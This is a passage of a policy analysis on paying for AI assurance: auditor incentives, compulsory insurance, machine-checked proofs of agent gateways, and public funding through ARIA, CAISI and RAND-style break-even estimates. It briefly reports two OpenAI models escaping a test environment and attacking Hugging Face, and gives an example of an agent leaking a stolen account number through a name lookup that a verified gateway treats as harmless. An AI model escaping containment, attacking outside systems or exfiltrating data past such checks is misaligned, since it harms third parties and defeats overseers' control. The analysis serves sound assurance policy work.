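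It is harder to get auditors to work carefully when companies behave unsafely no matter who audits them. In Bova's main example, a careful auditor catches each unsafe company 60% of the time and must catch both of two competing companies to keep its payment. The chance of catching both is 36%, so the auditor loses $568,000 on average. A payment above about $2.8 million would make careful work worthwhile even in this case. But it would also attract careful auditors to markets where the risk is small, where they would slow down companies that society would prefer to leave alone.

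The scheme also depends on the government discovering failures later. It would probably learn that an audited AI agent had shut down a hospital's computers, but not that a hiring filter had wrongly rejected 400 people. Gujarat's method of re-checking a random sample is better for harms spread across many people, because nobody has to notice the damage. The auditor must also still have the money when the government asks for it, so it would be better for a fund to hold back the payment for a few years.

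### Can insurers choose the checker?

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens, which gives it a reason to buy assurance beforehand. Insurance can extend this incentive to firms that couldn't pay for the harm themselves. The start-up described earlier, which had a 1% chance of causing $50 million of harm, declined a $100,000 guarantee because it could lose only its $2 million in assets. If the law required it to carry $50 million of cover, an insurer would have to charge at least $500,000. Buying the guarantee would remove nearly all of that charge, so the start-up would save almost $400,000 after paying for the guarantee.

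Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that such insurance should be compulsory. The paper responds to proposals for licensed private verifiers, including the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. Connecticut has already set up a pilot with up to five verifiers. In most of these schemes, developers would choose and pay the verifier, as banks chose and paid the agencies that gave risky securities high ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The state could withdraw a lenient verifier's licence, but to spot leniency it would need much of the expertise it was relying on verifiers to provide. An insurer has its own incentive to choose an accurate assessor, because it loses money if it underestimates the risk.

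Supporters of private verifiers often point to Underwriters Laboratories, which now charges manufacturers to test their products and whose safety mark appears on billions of them. Weil replies that fire insurers backed the laboratory when it began in 1894, because they had to pay when faulty wiring burned down a building, and that it built its reputation while it answered to those insurers. Weil argues that charging manufacturers still works because the person who buys a toaster is usually the person it might burn, and so wants a reliable mark. A cyberattack by an AI agent may instead hurt a company that never bought the agent.

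Some insurers already cover AI. According to Weil, Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies for losses from chatbot errors. Other insurers want to exclude AI losses from their policies. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues urged governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to do so, and to insist on explicit cover for AI risks when they buy AI from frontier developers.

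Insurers dislike losses that happen together. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to an AI failure. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and has less than a 1 in 500 chance of paying more than $20 million. If the companies all use the same model and a single flaw would make them all fail at once, the insurer has a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The expected payout is still $10 million a year, but the insurer needs about 50 times as much capital in reserve.

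Rare disasters are also difficult because there are too few past cases to estimate how often they happen. Weil points out that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had much experience of losses, and charged more where they were unsure. That works only for losses an insurer can pay. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than any insurer could cover. For a catastrophe on that scale, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, so Weil would also make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

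One of Weil's proposals for larger losses would make every frontier developer help pay for a catastrophe that any of them causes. American reactor owners already share the cost of nuclear accidents in this way. Each company would then have a reason to care about its rivals' safety, but a careful company might have to pay for damage caused by a careless one.

Insurance does much less for diffuse harm. If applicants never learn that a hiring filter treated them unfairly, they won't make claims, and the insurer has no reason to charge the employer for their losses. Compulsory insurance would then leave the employer bearing about the same share of those losses as before.

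### What changes when the evidence is a proof?

In Gujarat, repeating a measurement meant sending a technician to the plant, so the researchers repeated only one in five. By contrast, anyone with the files can re-check a machine-checked proof, often for a few dollars of computing, so the developer can pay any company or use any AI model to write the proof. The conflict of interest then arises in writing the specification and choosing its assumptions.

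The gateway shows how this might happen. Suppose a developer proves that an AI agent can connect only to network addresses on the bank's approved list. To reach a named site, a computer first looks up the site's numerical address in a directory, and the specification treats this lookup as harmless. But an agent could put a stolen account number into the name it looks up, and a thief who runs the directory for that name would receive it. The theorem would still be true, because the agent would never connect to a forbidden address.

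Closing this gap might cost the developer $40,000 in new code, proof and review. If there is a 1% chance of a $5 million theft through it, the expected loss is $50,000, so the gap is worth closing. But a developer that bears only 20% of the loss would save an expected $10,000 by closing it, so it would prefer a reviewer who accepts the assumption. A reviewer who charges $10,000 per job and hopes for five more from the same developer could lose $50,000 in future fees by rejecting the assumption.

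If the bank or a random draw picks the reviewer, leniency no longer helps to win those jobs, but the reviewer may still be careless. Suppose a careful review takes an extra $3,000 of the reviewer's time and always finds the gap, while a careless one never does. A second reviewer re-checks one specification in five and, in those checks, finds a missed gap half the time. A careless reviewer then has a 10% chance of being caught, so the penalty must exceed $30,000 to make care worthwhile. That is more than the fee, but exclusion from future assignments could cost the reviewer as much. If the second reviewer checks every specification, the chance of being caught rises to 50% and the penalty needs to exceed only $6,000. Withholding the fee is then enough, but the second reviews would cost $10,000 per gateway instead of an average of $2,000.

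With one re-check in five, the total cost is $14,875. Independence matters for the $12,000 spent on reviews but not for the $2,875 spent on the proof.

Publishing the specification and its assumptions lets other people look for mistakes at their own expense. Customers, academics and especially competitors may have good reasons to look. The specification and assumptions are also easier to publish than the evidence from an embedded assessment, which often includes trade secrets. But publication helps only if someone reads them, and a specification as long as the Signal library's could take a specialist months to review.

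The bank must also confirm that the program it runs is the one in the proof. It can compare digital fingerprints of the installed and verified programs. If the developer runs the gateway on its own computers, the bank needs an inspector or a cryptographic check, and it shouldn't let the developer choose the inspector.

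## What should governments and donors pay for?

A developer can recover the cost of a proof from the customers who rely on it, but charging for a proof checker, a formal description of a processor or a verified library is much harder, because anyone can copy them. Governments and donors should pay for these shared tools first, and should rarely pay for proofs of one company's product. Large research programmes are harder to judge, because a calculation that justifies spending $10 billion on safer AI does little to show which programmes should get the money.

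### Which work is a public good?

A funder can check whether each item is a public good, meaning that many people can share it and it is hard to exclude those who don't pay. The funder should also ask who would pay otherwise, since a grant for work that a company has already budgeted for achieves nothing new.

| What the money buys | Can many use it at once? | Can the supplier exclude non-payers? | Would someone else pay? | Case for public money |
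|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open proof tools | Yes | Not once they are public | Sometimes | Good |
| Proofs of widely used open-source libraries | Yes | Not once they are public | Sometimes for the first proof, less often for upkeep | Good, especially for upkeep |
| Shared specifications of processors and languages | Yes | Not once they are public | Seldom | Strongest |
| Training of experts | No, except for teaching materials | Yes | Partly | Moderate |
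| A proof of one company's product | Only its customers | Yes | Usually, if the company is liable | Weak, because it subsidises one firm |

The proof language Lean easily passes this test. It began at Microsoft, and since 2023 a non-profit has developed it with money from donors, including the Simons and Sloan foundations. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both used it for proofs described earlier, and both could easily have paid for it.

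Proofs of open-source libraries also pass this test. By the earlier estimates, each proof costs between $9,100 and $91,000. If a proof saves each of 10,000 companies $50, it is worth $500,000, but no single company would buy it. Anthropic paid for proofs of 123 libraries anyway, so upkeep may now be the larger funding gap. A library's volunteers may release several versions a year, and each version needs a new proof.

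Shared specifications have the strongest claim to government and donor funding because they are more useful when everyone works from the same one. A grant for another formal specification of C would only add to the dozens of incompatible ones. A funder can instead require several research groups to agree on one specification before it pays them, which an ordinary customer would struggle to do.

Employers have reason to train too few experts, because rivals can hire them away. Suppose a company spends $100,000 teaching a programmer to write specifications, and this adds $60,000 a year to the value of the programmer's work. If a rival hires the programmer after a year, the company loses $40,000. But an expert's time isn't a public good, because only one employer can use it at once, and experts earn higher pay for their skills. Public money for training is therefore easiest to defend when it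 pays for free courses, or for people who then spend some years on tools that everyone can use.

A proof of one company's gateway fails the test because only the company's customers benefit. In the earlier example with 500 banks, they could cover the cost for about $26 each. If outsiders would bear most of the harm, the company may still buy too little assurance, but a grant would make taxpayers pay to reduce a risk that the company created. Liability or a legal requirement would make the company pay instead. The proof would pass the test if the company let anyone use it and the gateway, because the grant would then fund something public.

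### Safeguarded AI in Britain

The Safeguarded AI programme, run by the British research agency ARIA, is the clearest example of public spending on formal assurance for AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme started in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027.

ARIA's programme began with a more ambitious political goal than it has now. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the original aim, in early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a verified system that checks the AI's proposed actions before they are carried out. The idea came from the guaranteed safe AI framework.

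Ammann, the programme's director, gives two reasons for the revised thesis of May 2026. First, AI had progressed faster than ARIA expected, so the agency cancelled its plan to spend £18 million on adapting machine-learning models and moved the money into proof tools. Second, timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The first change moved nearly a third of the budget away from work that AI companies were already doing at far greater expense.

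The tools should let many AI agents work together to write and check proofs about physical systems as well as software. Most proof software stores text files for people to read. ARIA wants a shared database that accepts a new fact only with a valid proof and lets agents try many approaches in parallel. It also wants tools that help people examine the specifications, for example by showing them awkward cases and hidden assumptions.

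Some systems have too many possible states for a proof to go through them case by case, so the programme is also interested in certificates, which are mathematical objects that establish a property and are much easier to check than to find. Suppose a room is $x$ degrees from its target temperature, and a controller reduces that gap to $0.8x$ every minute. The quantity $V(x) = x^2$ then falls to $0.64x^2$ each minute, which shows that the temperature approaches the target from any starting point without anyone having to simulate them all. Nobody could write down a suitable $V$ by hand for a neural network that controls a power grid, but AI might be able to learn one, and a small trusted program could then check it.

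Most of this work passes the public-good test because ARIA makes the tools open source or permissively licensed by default. Projects that apply the tools may stay proprietary. Ammann reasonably argues that commercial use can help verified systems spread, but a grant for a proprietary product still partly subsidizes its owner.

There are few results to judge so far. The revised thesis sets out goals and open questions instead of describing systems in use. ARIA lists more than a dozen theory projects, several already closed. Together, they should produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages for models and specifications. By May 2026, the agency had committed all the money for tools but not all the money for applications.

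The programme could cover its cost without a spectacular success. ARIA looks for applications that could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year once they mature. If the tools brought one application worth £200 million a year into use four months sooner, the gain would be about £67 million. It would be hard to show that ARIA's tools caused the gain, because private AI provers are improving so quickly. The tools will also need maintenance after 2027, which Ammann lists among the questions ARIA hasn't settled.

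### The UK's assurance roadmap

Britain also planned to support ordinary third-party assessment. In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new assessment methods, and a consortium to draft a code of ethics and a skills framework for assessors. It predicted that the assurance industry's contribution to the economy could grow from £1.01 billion to more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if businesses overcame the barriers to adopting AI.

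The code and framework would be public goods, since every assessor could use them. A new method would be one only if the firm that receives the grant has to share it. The fund equals about 1% of the industry's yearly contribution, so it could pay for some shared research but would hardly affect the amount of assurance that companies buy.

Keir Starmer's government published the roadmap and left office in 2026. By late that year, there seemed to be no public announcement of an award from the fund or of its cancellation. The roadmap therefore shows what one government intended to buy, but not yet whether it was worth buying.

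### American programmes and proposals

The US government has long paid for formal verification, including DARPA's work on the seL4 helicopter. In 2023, the National Science Foundation funded a $20 million programme on the safety of systems that learn with Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Trustworthy AI has been an aim of federal research plans since 2016, according to the Federation of American Scientists' analysis *Trust Issues*. But the University of Chicago's *Federal budget cuts threaten to decimate America’s AI superiority* puts all federal research spending on AI at well under $4 billion a year.

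The most carefully costed proposal is for testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluates advanced models for the government. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that CAISI has about $15 million and needs $84 million a year to do everything the government's AI Action Plan asks of it. The $84 million includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for running tests and tracking progress. A minimal version would cost $26 million, close to the $27 million in the president's budget request for 2027. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on this work as Britain does, it would spend $850 million.

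Methods for testing models are public goods when CAISI publishes them. Some will have to stay secret, such as those that explain how to recognise progress on a biological weapon, but the whole country still benefits when the government knows the test results. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes enlarging CAISI and making the evaluation of advanced models one of its core functions.

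*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) proposes two further ways to spend federal money. The first is a fellowship that would support early-career researchers and recruit some of them to award small, fast grants. It would cost about $40 million a year, including the grants. The second is a consortium of companies, universities and government, led by DARPA and the NSF. Companies would contribute computing and access to their models. In return, they would keep full commercial rights to the results, which the government could use for its own purposes. Those terms could attract companies, but firms outside the consortium might have to pay for what taxpayers had funded. Requiring the consortium to publish its basic tools and specifications would mostly solve that problem.

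In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) responded with *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, which calls for more federal research. ARI describes assurance as a collective good that the market won't supply fast enough, and wants Congress to pass the Reliable AI Research Act. It also welcomes AI Forge, a new DARPA programme, as a sign that the administration sees the need. ARI emphasises research on understanding models, making them resist attacks and aligning their behaviour with people's intentions. Formal proof could contribute to some of that research, but probably only a small part of the money would fund it.

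### Would a $10 billion programme pay for itself?

In March 2026, RAND published a study of a $10 billion national research programme on trustworthy AI. According to *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026), a Society Speaks discussion page about the study, RAND used break-even analysis to test whether the investment could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. The programme covers trustworthiness in general, so the study applies only indirectly to formal proof.

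Break-even analysis is useful when nobody can predict how well research will work. Instead of guessing its effect, one calculates the smallest effect that would cover its cost. If AI failures would otherwise cost $H$ over the period that matters, and the programme costs $C$, it has to prevent a fraction

$$r = \frac{C}{H}$$

of those losses. The following figures are illustrations, not RAND's own estimates.

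| Expected losses from AI failures over ten years | Share that $10 billion of research must prevent |
|---|---|
| $20 billion | 50% |
| $200 billion | 5% |
| $2 trillion | 0.5% |
| $34 trillion | 0.03% |

The last row represents a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in the United States, about 340 million people. It values each life at $10 million, as Jones does in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* At that value, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's economic output per person. The paper finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of its scenarios, even without counting future generations. That would be about $300 billion a year, so a single payment of $10 billion is small by comparison.

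Less extreme losses are easier to estimate, though still uncertain. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), another RAND paper, cites earlier work on plausible AI incidents that would each cost millions to billions of dollars. Many such incidents together could take away much of the benefit of AI without any single catastrophe. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) suggests that the government should have severe AI risks priced in advance, as it has required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. This would help show which row of the table is closest to the truth.

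Different assumptions could reverse a favourable result. Suppose expected losses are $200 billion, spread evenly over ten years. If the programme has only a one-in-ten chance of producing methods that developers adopt, it has to prevent 50% of the losses when it succeeds, instead of 5%. If companies would have made the same discoveries two years later anyway, only two years of prevention count, and the programme has to prevent 25% of the losses in those years. People may also use AI more if they trust it more. With 5% fewer failures per task and 10% more tasks, total failures rise by 4.5%, although the extra tasks also bring benefits.

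A shortage of qualified people could also make the money less effective. Spread over five years, $10 billion is $2 billion a year, more than half of current federal spending on AI research. That would pay for about 5,700 technical employees at IFP's estimate of about $350,000 each per year. If there are too few, employers will compete for the same people and much of the money will go into higher salaries. A programme of that size would have to start with training and grow slowly.

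The bottom row has a different weakness, which is that nobody could measure whether a research programme had reduced the chance of extinction by one part in 3,400, so supporters of almost any method can claim their method would. A funder who accepts the 1% risk has good reason to spend money on AI safety, but still has to find out which research reduces the risk most per dollar.

### Does public money displace private money?

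Private money for proof tools is arriving quickly. The company &Truth has raised $70 million, roughly as much as ARIA's whole programme will spend. Theorem, which worked with Anthropic on the library proofs, offers its services to open-source projects for free. If governments pay for the same work, these companies may spend less.

ARI points to medicine, where it says money from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) increased the number of patents without crowding out private investment. The economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues estimated that every extra $10 million in NIH grants led to about 2.7 more private-sector patents overall. But the NIH mostly funds basic biology, years before a company has anything to sell. Proof tools already have customers and investors, so public money is more likely to displace private investment.

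Displacing a private seller can sometimes be worthwhile, because a public tool reaches people the seller would exclude. Suppose a new prover costs $3 million to build and is worth $20,000 each to 200 large companies and $2,000 each to 800 small ones. A private seller that has to set one price will charge $20,000 and take in $4 million, because charging $2,000 would bring in only $2 million. The small companies then go without the tool. If the government pays for the prover and gives it away, they gain $1.6 million. If raising the tax costs the economy an extra 25 cents per dollar, or $750,000, the public version is still better by $850,000. But if the seller can offer small companies a discount, they get the tool anyway, and the public version wastes $750,000.

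There is evidence on this from the human genome, which a publicly funded project and a company, Celera, sequenced at the same time. Celera restricted the use of its data until the public project had covered the same genes. The economist Heidi Williams found that the genes Celera had held later attracted 20% to 30% less research and product development than comparable public ones. Private money helped Celera produce results quickly, but its restrictions made them less useful to everyone else.

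A funder can avoid displacing most private money by paying for work that investors neglect. Kraprayoon expects companies to fix visible failures that lose them customers or expose them to lawsuits, such as a chatbot that gives bad service. They have less reason to study abilities that emerge unexpectedly in new models, or harm from many agents interacting, where it is unclear who would be liable. In formal verification, the neglected work is writing shared specifications and maintaining old proofs. A company can withdraw a free offer whenever its plans change, and an open-source project that relies on the offer would then need someone else to pay. Where a good private tool already exists, a government could also pay its owner to license it free to the public instead of building a rival.

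### Donors who made their money from AI

Donors can decide faster than governments and fund projects in several countries, but much of their money now depends on the companies whose systems need checking. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, the non-profit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents, runs on a $36 million grant, and that Coefficient Giving funds it. A further $40 billion a year, more than ten times what the federal government spends on AI research, depended on two AI companies listing their shares.

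Anthropic has since gone public, but the money could disappear again. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Claude estimated 10%, but the commenter would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that several major donors and the companies' employees would lose heavily in such a crash.

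This makes donors a poor source of money for yearly running costs unless they set it aside in advance. Spending $5 million a year to maintain a set of public proofs would take an endowment of $125 million at a 4% return, and the endowment shouldn't hold AI shares. Donors with AI shares also have a conflict of interest when they pay for judgements about an AI company, though it matters much less when they pay for a proof checker.

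### Reasons to spend the money elsewhere

A government may back the wrong method. The New Lines Institute (2026) wants federal agencies to coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic. It argues that the most versatile forms of machine learning aren't becoming reliable enough for the most sensitive uses. Explicit rules can be easier to verify than a network's weights, but few people can predict which design will be useful in five years. ARIA had to cancel a major part of its own plan after about two years.

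Spreading the money reduces this risk. If five methods each have an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. But each method then gets a fifth of the money, which may be too little for any of them. Another solution is to pay for results. Kraprayoon suggests prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product if someone makes it. For example, it could promise $5 million for a verified image library that runs on ordinary servers and is no slower than the current one. Taxpayers would pay nothing if every method failed. Paying for results doesn't work for basic theory, because nobody can describe the result precisely enough to promise a price for it.

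Public money can also relieve developers of costs they should bear. ARI cited the attack by OpenAI's models to argue for federal research, on the grounds that the industry lacks both the incentives and the ability to solve the problem alone. But if developers expect taxpayers to fund the missing safety research after each incident, they have less reason to do it beforehand. Grants should therefore pay for knowledge that others can use, while developers pay to repair their own systems. A levy on developers could also help fund the shared research, so that taxpayers pay less.

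Testing and monitoring are the strongest alternative use of the money. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research by importance and tractability. Kraprayoon, who also worked on the survey, names three priorities for federal money: understanding and evaluating what new models can do, securing AI hardware and infrastructure, and preparing for large numbers of agents. Formal proof could help with infrastructure but isn't itself one of the three. Jackson argues for spending on resilience, because small failures in complicated systems combine in ways that nobody foresees, so some accidents will happen whatever precautions people take. Backup systems and emergency plans limit the damage even when no specification covered the cause.

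Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $84 million would cost $69 million a year. By the earlier estimates, the same money would pay for proofs of about 760 to 7,600 open-source libraries. The proofs would remove specified errors from software that millions of people use. CAISI's tests wouldn't fix that software, but the government might learn from them whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon, which it couldn't learn from the proofs.
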